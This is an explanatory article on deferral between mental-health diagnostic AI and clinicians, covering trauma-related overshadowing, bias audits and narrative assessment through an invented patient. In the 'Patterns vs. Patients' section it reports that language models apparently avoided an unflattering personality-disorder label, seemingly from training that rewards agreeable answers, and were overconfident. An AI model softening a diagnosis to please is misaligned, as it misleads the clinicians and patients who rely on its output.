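# How diagnostic AI in mental health care should defer to clinicians when patients have vulnerable histories

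## What does it mean for a diagnostic system to defer, and which patients are at issue?

A clinical decision-support system is software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, risk score, priority or treatment suggestion for a particular patient. In mental health care, these systems work from questionnaire answers, health records or interview transcripts. Their output covers judgments that psychiatrists and psychologists used to make unaided, such as which disorder a person most likely has or how soon that person needs an appointment. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) reserves the term for tools that recommend treatment and lists diagnosis separately, but the wider sense is more useful because a wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong treatment.

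Most people who build or study diagnostic AI want a clinician to keep the final say. Deference here means any arrangement in which the system gives way to a clinician. The system might only show its answer, give no answer in some cases, wait for a signature, or change its answer when a clinician objects. These arrangements work quite differently in practice, and the choice between them matters most for patients with a vulnerable history, meaning facts in their past, such as trauma, abuse, psychiatric admission or earlier misdiagnosis, that make an error more likely or more harmful.

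### The tools in use in late 2026

Software that transcribes sessions and drafts notes has spread quickly, but the Boston psychiatrist John Torous told NPR that he was not yet seeing much clinical use of AI (*AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, 2026). The main exception is intake, where the British company Limbic makes chatbots that patients talk to before they see a clinician. Limbic's chief executive told NPR that its products reach 63% of the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and patients in 13 US states.

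*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the intake tool Limbic Access works. (Limbic's chief executive is a co-author.) A patient opens the chatbot on a service's web page and answers through free text, buttons and checkboxes. The software administers standard questionnaires for depression and general anxiety, and adds others for specific anxiety disorders if the most likely problem is still unclear. It then adds a report to the health record with a risk level, the primary and secondary problems it has inferred, the questionnaire scores and the problem the patient named as the main one. The practitioner who will assess the patient can read the report before the appointment.

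Other intake chatbots follow a fixed decision tree, and some run on large language models, which can interpret free conversation. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies and found that language models correctly identified 84% to 93% of people with depression or anxiety and correctly ruled out 80% to 96% of those without. These results are good, but several of the studies compared the model with another questionnaire rather than a clinician's diagnosis.

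Risk scores require no input from the patient. An algorithm uses health records or registry data to estimate the probability of suicide or self-harm. Services typically set a threshold, such as the top 5% of scores, and give clinicians a list of the high-risk patients above it. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Because these outcomes are rare, only 6% to 17% of the patients flagged as high-risk later had one. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the scores are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment.

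Some language models suggest a diagnosis outright. Sun, Yu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centers and asked for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, came close in another 16.3% and missed in 12.0%. It did worse with adolescents (61%) than with patients aged 60 and over (79%). The overall result is harder to interpret because the researchers ran the test in January 2025, on models that are now old. Psychiatrists had also written the notes, so someone with training had already done the interview and picked out what was relevant.

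*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder set of 712 hospital records spread across 76 disorders, which gave rare conditions more weight than they would have on a ward. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right broad category about 81% of the time, but the exact disorder only 54% and 60% of the time, respectively.

In research settings, language models also conduct the interview. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built one agent to question the patient and another to read the transcript and rank possible diagnoses for an expert. The top-ranked diagnosis was right for 60.5% of 81 simulated patients. As of January 2026, no medical device for mental health contained a language model, according to Verhees, Wiest and colleagues (2026) in *Blocking the Reflection*.

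### Why a psychiatric diagnosis is hard to check

Psychiatry has almost nothing like the blood test a cardiologist can order when they doubt a suggested diagnosis of heart attack. Doctors use laboratory tests and scans mainly to rule out physical causes of psychiatric symptoms, and Verhees and colleagues list the lack of biological markers as an obstacle to modeling individual patients. The check on a psychiatric diagnosis is usually another clinician's opinion, and clinicians often disagree.

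Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed one or two of nine cases from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Two doctors picking at random in the usual proportions would agree 13% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48. Values below 0.67 are conventionally considered poor. The doctors' experience made no significant difference.

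Real consultations could go better, because a doctor can ask questions, or worse, because two doctors will hear different things. Boberg and colleagues think worse is more likely. Results also varied widely between cases. For the case of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive fears and repeated rituals, 92% of doctors gave the intended answer. For one case of schizophrenia that included obsessive symptoms, 41% answered OCD and 37% schizophrenia. The doctors who answered OCD seem to have focused on the most noticeable feature and given too little weight to the decisive one.

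This affects how to read every accuracy figure for diagnostic software. When GPT-4's output differs from a discharge diagnosis, either may be wrong. And when a service promises that a clinician will check the output, another clinician might judge it differently.

### What makes a history vulnerable

The first kind of vulnerable history is an earlier misdiagnosis. Verhees and colleagues note that people with bipolar disorder or psychosis often wait a long time for the correct diagnosis. Many receive other diagnoses in the meantime, and these stay in the record along with the prescriptions that came with them. In the test on 9,923 inpatients, Sun and colleagues removed the admission diagnoses but left drug names in the notes. They suspect that mentions of lithium and clozapine sometimes revealed the diagnosis, which would have raised the model's score. If a patient was prescribed lithium because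 of a mistaken diagnosis, a model that relies on the drug name would presumably repeat the mistake.

A history of trauma or abuse can seem to explain almost any symptom, so a clinician or a model may attribute symptoms to it and miss the actual condition, an error known as diagnostic overshadowing. An earlier psychiatric admission can have a similar effect. It also makes a false high-risk flag more harmful, because the flag might send someone back to a ward they found frightening or lead them to say less next time.

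These examples call for caution for two separate reasons. The system may be wrong more often about patients like this, or its mistakes may do more damage even if they are no more frequent than usual. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it does, so an increase in either is enough to justify extra care, but the remedies differ. Better data or a better model can make errors less frequent. Each remaining error can still do as much damage, so mistakes also need to be easy to catch and undo. Clinician review reduces the chance of error only if the clinician is less likely than the system to be misled by the same history, and that needs evidence.

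A vulnerable history does not always make a system less accurate, and some histories, such as self-harm, can make a flag far more likely to be correct. Spittal and colleagues calculated how often a flag would be correct in different populations if it were ten times as common among people who go on to have the outcome as among people who do not. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% of flagged people would do so. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66% of flagged patients would do so.

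### A patient to follow: Ruth

Ruth is an invented patient, aged 36. Since her late teens she has feared contamination, washed her hands until they cracked and gone back to check the stove and the front door. Last year a man assaulted her on her way home. She now sleeps badly, avoids that street and checks the locks more than ever. She refers herself to a talking-therapy service through an intake chatbot and mentions the assault in her first message. The system's report ranks post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) first.

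This suggestion is reasonable. Ruth might have PTSD, OCD that the assault has made worse, or both. Timing is the best way to tell these apart, since her rituals began more than fifteen years before the assault. This is easy to miss because the standard depression and anxiety questionnaires cover only the past two weeks. If the service treats her only for PTSD and she has OCD, the rituals that take up hours of her day will continue. If a reviewer removes a correct PTSD label, she loses treatment for the assault.

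Both software and clinicians are also weak on cases like hers. In the *MentalSeek-Dx* test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 85% on OCD and related disorders but 42.5% on stress-related disorders, which include PTSD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.5% and 52.5%. The test excluded every patient with more than one disorder, so the results cannot show how the models would handle someone with both OCD and PTSD. *MentalBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the American diagnostic manual, found that models struggle when several diagnoses are plausible. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025), a conference abstract that pools 93 studies, put agreement between clinicians at 0.60 for PTSD, the lowest of the disorders compared, and 0.73 for OCD, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The studies varied a great deal, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

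Software can miss PTSD as well as over-diagnose it. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Coifman (2026) had language models screen patients' own narratives. When the models missed PTSD, their written rationales often listed the symptoms and then mentioned that the person was coping, was working or had support. If Ruth had written that she was managing fine at her job, the same system might have dropped PTSD altogether.

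### Four forms of deference

In the lightest form of deference, the system only advises. It shows its answer, nothing follows automatically, and the clinician decides. Limbic Access mostly works this way. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, likewise states that software may inform a decision but the clinician remains accountable for it. In Ruth's case, the practitioner opens the record, sees PTSD in the report and then calls her. The practitioner is responsible for the whole diagnosis, including noticing that the report's first line may be wrong, but has read that line before hearing Ruth speak.

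In a handover, the system gives no answer of its own on a case and passes it to a clinician, who starts without a suggestion. The triage program in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* sent severe and inconclusive cases to a psychiatrist and milder ones to online therapy. Of the 79 patients in the two milder groups, 29 later needed a psychiatrist. Which patients reach a clinician depends on what triggers the handover. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their system, which can withhold a diagnosis when the evidence is thin or the criteria are unmet, with two psychologists on 101 interviews with volunteers. The psychologists withheld a diagnosis in 58 interviews. The system also withheld one in 39 of those but offered one in the other 19. Ruth's case could easily be like those 19. If the software rates PTSD as highly likely, a trigger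 based on uncertainty will not send her to a clinician. A rule that hands over every patient who reports an assault would, but it would also hand over many patients whom the system had diagnosed correctly.

A hold keeps the system's answer but suspends its effect until a clinician approves it. Ruth's PTSD label and her referral for trauma therapy sit in a queue, and she hears nothing until a clinician approves, edits or rejects them. This prevents the label from taking effect before anyone has reviewed it, but it makes Ruth wait. The clinician also has a narrower task than in a handover, judging a finished answer instead of forming one, and a hurried reviewer can do that with a click.

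Finally, the system can revise its answer when the clinician disagrees or adds a fact. If Ruth's practitioner adds that the checking began at nineteen, the system rightly moves OCD to the top. But if the practitioner had only written "I think this is all trauma" in response to a correct suggestion of OCD, and the system had switched to PTSD, it would have deferred just as fully and left Ruth worse off. Revision relies on the clinician to start the disagreement and then to work out whether the new answer reflects evidence or only the objection.

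Services can combine these forms of deferral, and a single product may defer on one output but not another. Limbic Access only advises on diagnosis, but when a patient reports suicidal intent, it immediately directs them to emergency services and alerts the mental health service. It does this without waiting for approval, and few people would want it to wait in that situation.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

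All of these arrangements depend on what the clinician does with the system's output. Trust is the belief that the system is dependable, while reliance is acting on its output. A clinician can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, one with eight assessments that day may doubt the software and still copy its answer into the record. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows the output if it is correct and not if it is wrong, which rules out always accepting it or always refusing it.

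Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Ruth's practitioner would show it by reading "PTSD", asking only about the assault and confirming the label. Clinicians can also give a machine's output too little weight. Verhees and colleagues cite an experiment from general medicine in which doctors who could consult a language model mostly stuck to their own first ideas and scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%. Those were written cases with agreed answers, so it was possible to tell who was wrong. In Ruth's case, a second clinician might agree with the software, the practitioner or neither.

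## Does a patient's history mislead clinicians and AI systems?

A patient's history can mislead both clinicians and AI systems. When a researcher gave clinicians and language models the same written cases, a past sexual assault led clinicians to the wrong diagnosis far more often than it did the models. The cases were short and the models are now old, but this is the most direct evidence available on trauma, and it gives reason to doubt that clinicians are the natural safeguard.

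### How an assault can hide OCD

Research on diagnostic overshadowing began in the 1980s with people who had developmental disabilities. Clinicians often missed these patients' phobias or psychosis because the disability was so noticeable, according to the review of this research in *Assessing the Existence of Trauma-Related Diagnostic Overshadowing in Adult Populations* (Wislocki, 2023).

Ruth's assault might have the same effect. Her practitioner reads about it first and interprets her other symptoms in light of it. Checking the locks looks like the watchfulness that often follows an attack, and avoiding the street and sleeping badly fit too. The hand-washing has no obvious link to the assault, but it could pass for a sign of stress. PTSD explains most of what Ruth has reported, so the practitioner sees little reason to keep looking, and nobody asks when the checking began. The practitioner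 offers Ruth cognitive processing therapy, which works on a patient's beliefs about the trauma. She needed exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing the ritual. The PTSD label stays in her record, and the next clinician starts from it.

Considering PTSD is sensible, because the diagnosis requires a trauma and some traumas, such as sexual assault, lead to it more often than others. The mistake is to overestimate how strongly the history points to PTSD. Wislocki cites estimates that nearly 90% of American adults have experienced a trauma, and far fewer develop PTSD. Trauma also makes other disorders more likely. The Mental Elf, a website that summarizes mental health research, describes a review in which people exposed to trauma had 2.9 times the odds of having any mental disorder. Ruth's assault is therefore a reason to think she may be unwell,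 but it is much weaker evidence of which disorder she has.

### Clinicians and models on the same cases

Wislocki recruited 232 mental health professionals with an average of 15 years of experience. More than two thirds had some training in trauma treatment. Each read two short cases, one about a patient with OCD and another about a patient with a substance use disorder. One of the two patients had been through a trauma, either a serious car accident or a sexual assault. The cases included enough symptoms to support the intended diagnosis and none that pointed to PTSD. The symptoms had clearly started before the trauma, so the trauma could not have caused them and the correct diagnosis was the same with or without it.

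The clinicians rated the likelihood of several diagnoses from 1 to 7 and then picked one. They answered similar questions about treatment.

Wislocki (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, gave the same cases and questions to four language models: ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3. The pair of cases had eight versions, which varied the patient's sex and the type of trauma. Each model answered each version 20 times, always in a new browser session. The main tables do not give the models' choices without trauma. The results for the OCD case were as follows:

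| OCD case | No trauma | Car accident | Sexual assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians choosing OCD | 84.7% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| Clinicians choosing PTSD | 0.8% | 18.2% | 42.4% |
| Model answers choosing OCD | – | 100% | 90.6% |
| Model answers choosing PTSD | – | 0% | 9.4% |
| Clinicians' average PTSD rating | 1.97 | 4.41 | 5.78 |
| Models' average PTSD rating | 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.65 |

When a patient with OCD had no history of trauma, one of 118 clinicians chose PTSD, compared with 25 of 59 when the patient had been sexually assaulted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose OCD every time. Llama made all of the models' mistakes, choosing PTSD in 15 of its 40 answers about the patient who had been sexually assaulted.

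The effect was weaker for substance use. Clinicians chose the right diagnosis 96.4% of the time when the case included no trauma and 84.0% when it included a sexual assault. The models were right in 158 of 160 answers about the assault version. Clinicians' treatment choices changed more than their diagnoses, with the share who picked motivational interviewing, the intended treatment, falling from 64.5% to 38.0%. Some clinicians evidently recognized the substance use disorder but still chose a different treatment because of the assault.

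The models look much worse on the ratings. In the OCD case with a sexual assault, they rated PTSD about as likely as the clinicians did. Adding the assault raised the models' average rating by 4.65 points, compared with 3.81 for the clinicians. Some increase makes sense, because PTSD is close to impossible without a trauma, but the models' average of 5.65 out of 7 is very high for a patient with no PTSD symptoms.

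The models still chose correctly because they rated OCD even higher, at 6.79 on average. Clinicians rated the two disorders almost equally, OCD at 5.86 and PTSD at 5.78, and their choices split accordingly. The models' high PTSD ratings matter for how a clinical decision-support system presents its results. If it showed only its first choice, three of these four models would have given the right answer every time. If it listed every disorder above some level of likelihood, all four could have suggested PTSD to a clinician already inclined towards that diagnosis.

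There are several reasons not to read too much into the comparison:

- The clinicians could not interview anyone. This probably matters less than it seems, since the text already gave them the most important fact, that the symptoms came first. Still, a patient describing fifteen years of rituals might make more of an impression than a sentence in a survey.
- The 160 model answers in each condition are repeated runs of four models on the same few texts. They are not comparable to 160 independent opinions, so the statistical tests make the difference look more certain than it is.
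- Wislocki ran the models in January 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models could be better or worse at this. No replication seems to exist. In early December 2026, the journal's page for *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* listed seven later works that cite it, and none has a title that suggests one.
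- The patients had no symptoms of PTSD, whereas Ruth has some that could belong to either disorder.

The result for clinicians is better supported than the comparison because the clinicians were randomly assigned to their cases. An earlier experiment by Becker-Haimes and colleagues also found the bias in cases about children and adolescents, and Wislocki set out to extend that experiment to adults.

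### Race, gender and ambiguous symptoms

Researchers have tested for demographic bias the same way, by keeping the symptoms fixed and changing the patient's demographics. Much of the apparent inconsistency in their results may be due to differences in how clear the cases were and what the researchers measured.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers on 1,152 short cases written for the study. Half were clear cases of anorexia, which the models almost always diagnosed correctly, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous. In one, for example, a patient had lost weight and become withdrawn after a stressful event but denied being preoccupied with food. The patient's race made a large difference in these ambiguous cases. The models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients,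 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia most often in Asian patients, at 46% compared with 25% for White patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones.

The ambiguous cases had no single right answer, so these figures measure unequal treatment, not error rates. Oddly, the models never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers, which means they must have diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Such a clean split across ten models could mean that the texts differed in some other way, although McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical wording within each matched pair was identical. They also chose widely used models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, over the best ones available, and forced each to give a single diagnosis.

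Other audits found little racial difference in the main diagnosis but problems in other parts of the output. Pendse and colleagues took 97 psychiatric training cases and varied names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models they tested, found at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, but in 70.3% it added a diagnosis that was not in the answer key. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race, though it was lower for non-binary patients. The extra labels were unevenly spread, however. For instance, antisocial behavior appeared only among patients of color.

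*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) compared four models on ten cases, with the patient's race unstated, implied or given as African American. The diagnoses barely changed, but the proposed treatments were often worse when the model had information about race. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* reported that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases. The sample was small, and two psychologists scored the outputs by judgment. Still, an audit that checked only the first diagnosis would have missed both the worse treatments and the extra labels that Pendse and colleagues found.

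The way a case signals identity can also change the result. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) tested GPT-4o on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and found that the size and direction of its gender associations depended on whether the text used explicitly gendered words or only a name. In general medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex disparity in the models it audited. In one part of that work, which used six written cases, the only apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. An audit with so few cases can easily miss a real bias or report a false one.

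This evidence is also a reason for caution about the trauma experiment. Wislocki's OCD patient was a clear case, like the clear anorexia cases that the models in McCalla and colleagues' test got right for everyone. Those models became very sensitive to irrelevant facts when the symptoms were ambiguous. A model that ignores an assault when the OCD is obvious might not ignore it in Ruth's case, and clinicians might also do worse on her case than on the clear one. An experiment that varies the trauma in an ambiguous case and tests both clinicians and models is still missing.

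### Missing trauma, loaded language and wrong labels

In all these experiments, the history was accurate and the reader could see it. Real systems often work from health records, which can mislead them in other ways.

The first problem is unrecorded trauma. *Psychiatric diagnoses, trauma, and suicidiality* (2007) reports that only 7% of a highly traumatized group of psychiatric patients had a PTSD diagnosis, and suggests that staff tend not to ask about trauma. *Trauma exposure and co‐occurring ICD‐11 post‐traumatic stress disorder* reports that PTSD often goes undetected in people with other psychiatric disorders, partly because the symptoms overlap and partly because clinicians do not fully examine them. This is nearly the reverse of Ruth's problem, because the disorder already on record hides the effects of the trauma. Many traumatized patients appear in such records to have no trauma,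 so software trained on the records will learn to associate their symptoms with other diagnoses.

Developers and researchers can also lose the information when they decide what counts as a history. The suicide-risk model used for US veterans, for example, omitted military sexual trauma. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of 29,005 psychiatric patients in an emergency department and counted a history of trauma only if a clinician had already diagnosed a trauma-related disorder. This rule is practical for a large dataset, but under it Ruth has no history of trauma.

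Valentine and colleagues mainly studied the language in clinicians' notes. They had a language model label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view, then calculated the share of negative sentences. The average was 28% for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 22% for the others. Black patients had significantly higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the share of negative sentences. Black patients did not have more negative sentences than other groups, but their notes were shorter, so negative sentences made up a larger share. When the researchers looked at tone alone, more negative notes were associated with higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis and much lower odds of a trauma-related one.

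Valentine and colleagues found that negative language is associated with schizophrenia diagnoses, but their study can't establish which causes which. Clinicians who form a negative view of a patient may be quicker to diagnose schizophrenia, or people with schizophrenia may have more severe symptoms, which are hard to describe without sounding negative. Valentine and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely because their language model failed to label many of the most explicit sentences, which excluded some of the worst symptoms. This only partly answers the objection, since less extreme psychotic symptoms can sound negative too. Including tone and its interactions also improved the prediction only slightly, raising the share of variation explained from 19% to 20%.

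*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how terms like "non-compliant" and "poor historian" can be copied from one note to the next and influence later readers. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that clinicians view a "substance abuser" more negatively than someone with a "substance use disorder", and warns that AI-written notes can perpetuate such language. If a clinician once called Ruth a "poor historian", a later reader might discount her account of when the checking began.

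Wrong labels may be the hardest problem to notice. Developers often train a diagnostic model on past cases and use the recorded diagnosis as the correct answer. Suppose 100 patients with OCD are later sexually assaulted, and clinicians diagnose them at the same rates as in Wislocki's experiment. About 46 records will say OCD, 42 will say PTSD and 12 will say something else. A model that reproduced every label would score 100% but misdiagnose about 54 patients, while a model that correctly diagnosed all 100 would score about 46%, and its developers would probably conclude that it was broken. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same mistake.

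Labels can reflect social inequalities as well as clinical errors. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, a preprint about a model built from the records of 17,703 patients, warns that training data can include the effects of unequal access to care and of racial profiling by police who bring people to the hospital.

Even a correctly recorded history may be more informative for some patients than others. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* tested how well the frequency of past maltreatment identified mental health problems at age 12. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.84 for White youth and 0.67 for Black youth. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this gap. The gap may not be general, since there was no significant racial difference in how well maltreatment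 predicted later problems.

### When sending the case to a clinician makes things worse

The evidence suggests that, in clear cases, clinicians are more prone than the models to trauma-related overshadowing. Across all four models, about 91% of answers to the OCD case with a sexual assault were correct, compared with about 46% of clinicians' answers. Even Llama, the least accurate model, was right 62.5% of the time. If a service had handed those cases to clinicians, it would have replaced many correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

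These numbers make it harder to justify handing a case to a clinician simply because the patient has a history of trauma, since the assault that triggers the handover is also the fact most likely to mislead the clinician. They can't be used to predict results in real clinics, where patients are more complicated and clinicians can ask questions.

A hold might work better, because Ruth's practitioner would see the suggestion of OCD before deciding. But it might fail if the practitioner rejected the suggestion because of the assault. Wislocki tested clinicians and models separately, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would do together. If the software had suggested PTSD, the practitioner's agreement would be weak confirmation, because the assault could have misled both.

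Clinicians are still needed to ask about trauma that nobody has recorded, and to properly assess whether Ruth has PTSD as well as OCD. But a general instruction to check the system's diagnosis does nothing to counter overshadowing. It would probably help more to ask the reviewer a specific question, such as when each symptom began, before they see any label or read about the assault.

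## What does a narrative assessment add to a score or an automated diagnosis?

In a narrative assessment, the clinician works from the patient's own account of what happened, in what order and what it meant to them, instead of from a checklist or score. This uncovers facts that a questionnaire leaves out, such as the year Ruth began checking the stove. It is less clear that clinicians weigh those facts well. Research going back to the 1950s suggests that a simple formula often weighs information better, so the main reason to use narrative assessment is the information it gathers.

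### From interview to formulation

The assessment usually starts with an open interview. The clinician asks something broad, such as what has been happening lately, and lets the patient decide where to begin. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025) advises practitioners to avoid rigid checklists, use the patient's own words and work out what the patient means by a phrase like "there's not much point any longer". The technique also applies beyond suicide. If Ruth says that the house never feels right at night, her practitioner asks what would make it feel right.

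The clinician then puts the symptoms in order. Ruth's timeline might look like this:

| Symptom | When it began | Since the assault |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of contamination, hand-washing | Late teens | About the same |
| Checking the stove, door and locks | Age 19 | Much worse |
| Avoiding the street | After the assault | New |
| Sleeping badly | After the assault | New |

The dates matter because, under the American diagnostic manual, avoidance and intrusive memories count towards PTSD only if they began after the trauma. Poor sleep and being constantly on guard count if they began or got worse after it. Ruth's hand-washing started far too early to result from the assault, but her avoidance and poor sleep could be symptoms of PTSD. Her checking is still ambiguous because it began long before the assault but got worse afterwards.

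Her practitioner therefore needs to ask why she checks. Ruth might say the man could find out where she lives, which sounds like the alertness that follows an attack. If she says her sister will die unless she turns the key four times, that is much more typical of OCD. She could well say both. Asking why she sleeps badly also helps, since nightmares about the assault would support a diagnosis of PTSD and lying awake worrying about the stove would not.

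Now suppose Ruth had never washed or checked excessively before the assault and began doing both within a month of it. PTSD would become more likely. The practitioner could rule out long-standing OCD, but not OCD altogether, because it can also start after a trauma. Her questionnaire scores could be the same in both versions.

Finally, the clinician writes a formulation, ideally with the patient. This is an account of how the problems arose and what keeps them going. The broader version that NHS England describes covers the current problem, older factors behind it, what makes it worse, what maintains it and what protects the patient. Ruth's might read as follows:

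*Ruth has feared contamination and checked her home since her late teens. The rituals calm her for a few minutes, so she repeats them and never finds out what would happen if she stopped. After a man assaulted her last year, she began to check the locks more, sleep badly and avoid the street where it happened. It is still unclear whether she relives the assault. Her sister knows about the rituals and wants to help.*

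The narrative assessment suggests exposure and response prevention for the rituals and leaves open whether Ruth has PTSD until someone asks about it. Ruth can also read the assessment and correct it, which is hard to do with a questionnaire score.

The main drawback of a narrative assessment is that it is less consistent. Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models Across Versions, Prompting Techniques*, cite evidence that clinicians agree more often when they use structured interviews, and that differences in interview style are one reason they disagree. Patients also misremember dates. Direct evidence that a timeline makes diagnoses more accurate is hard to find, and the argument for it is mainly that clinicians need to know the order of events to apply the criteria properly. A reasonable compromise is to begin with open questions and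 then ask every patient the same few questions about dates.

### Language models reading life stories

Because psychiatric assessment depends heavily on interpreting what people say about their experiences, Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) consider it a relevant test for language models in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with transcripts of real patients' life stories and compared the models with clinicians.

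The patients came from a psychiatric hospital in Międzyrzecz, Poland, where two psychiatrists had confirmed each diagnosis on admission. Each patient spent 50 to 70 minutes telling an interviewer about their life. The researchers chose seven transcripts. Three were from patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and sense of self. Another three were from patients with narcissistic personality disorder, which involves an inflated self-image and a need for admiration. The seventh was from someone with no personality disorder.

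Sixteen models, some of them variants of the same model, read each transcript three times. Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years of experience, read each one once. The models and five of the clinicians gave a diagnosis without a list to choose from, rated its severity from 0 to 3 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The sixth clinician rated only severity.

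The overall score averages diagnosis and severity. Clinicians scored 43.57%, and the best model family, Google's Gemini Pro, scored 65.48%. On diagnosis alone, clinicians were right 51.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro was right 71.4% of the time. The results by disorder, averaged over all 16 models, were much more uneven:

| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline: share of cases found | 97.9% | 66.7% |
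| Borderline: share of labels that were correct | 72.7% | 100% |
| Borderline: F1 (combines the two) | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Narcissistic: share of cases found | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| Narcissistic: F1 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| No disorder: share of cases found | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Average confidence in the diagnosis (1–4) | 2.94 | 2.52 |

With a sample of only seven transcripts, one more correct diagnosis raises a reader's score by 14 percentage points. Twelve of the 16 models got exactly four sevenths of their diagnoses right, which is what a model would score if it recognized all three borderline patients and the healthy person but missed every narcissistic patient. The clinicians averaged 3.6 out of seven, so the typical model led by less than half a transcript. The result also depended largely on the choice of cases, since the models would have done very well with six borderline patients and very badly with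 six narcissistic ones.

The overall comparison also sets the best of many models against the average clinician. Psychotherapists averaged 2.33 more correct diagnoses than psychiatrists. The published averages imply that the two psychotherapists who gave diagnoses averaged five out of seven, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Two people are weak evidence about psychotherapists in general, but their result makes the claim that models outperform professionals look rather fragile.

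Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoided the narcissistic label because it is insulting and their training rewards agreeable answers. The severity ratings offer some support, since models correctly rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' disorder 41% of the time, compared with 22% for clinicians, and so seem to have detected that something was wrong. A direct test would be to give the models a neutral name for the disorder and see whether they use it more.

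The models were more confident than the clinicians and never chose the lowest confidence rating, "guessing", which clinicians chose for 19% of their diagnoses. Some clinicians cut their explanations short because they thought the transcript contained too little information, but the models never withheld a diagnosis for that reason. A service that relies on a model to report low confidence before handing a patient to a clinician would have handed over few of these patients, including few of the narcissistic patients the models nearly always misdiagnosed.

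The explanations differed in style too. The clinicians wrote briefly, and two simply copied passages from the transcripts. Clinicians used more words than the models did about the patient's sense of self, other people and time. The models wrote long, polished explanations full of words like "patterns", "persistent" and "rigid", and they mentioned violence more. This emphasis could be a problem in Ruth's case, although word counts can't show whether it changed any diagnosis. A fluent explanation isn't much evidence of accuracy, since Llama 3.3 tied for third place even though its explanations contained bad grammar and nonexistent Polish words.

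The study can't show how much the life stories helped, because nobody diagnosed the same patients from questionnaire scores. It also relied on a human interviewer to draw out the stories. Fong and colleagues gave 46 psychiatric cases to GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, both as prose and as outlines, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats for either model. Telling the same facts as a story doesn't seem to help a model much. If narrative assessment helps, it is probably because the interviewer learns things that nobody would otherwise have written down.

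### Overdiagnosis and fixed rules

When models can list several diagnoses, they tend to list too many. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, tested three models on cases from a teaching book that accompanies the American diagnostic manual. When the researchers simply asked for diagnoses, GPT-4o found 76.7% of the correct ones, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

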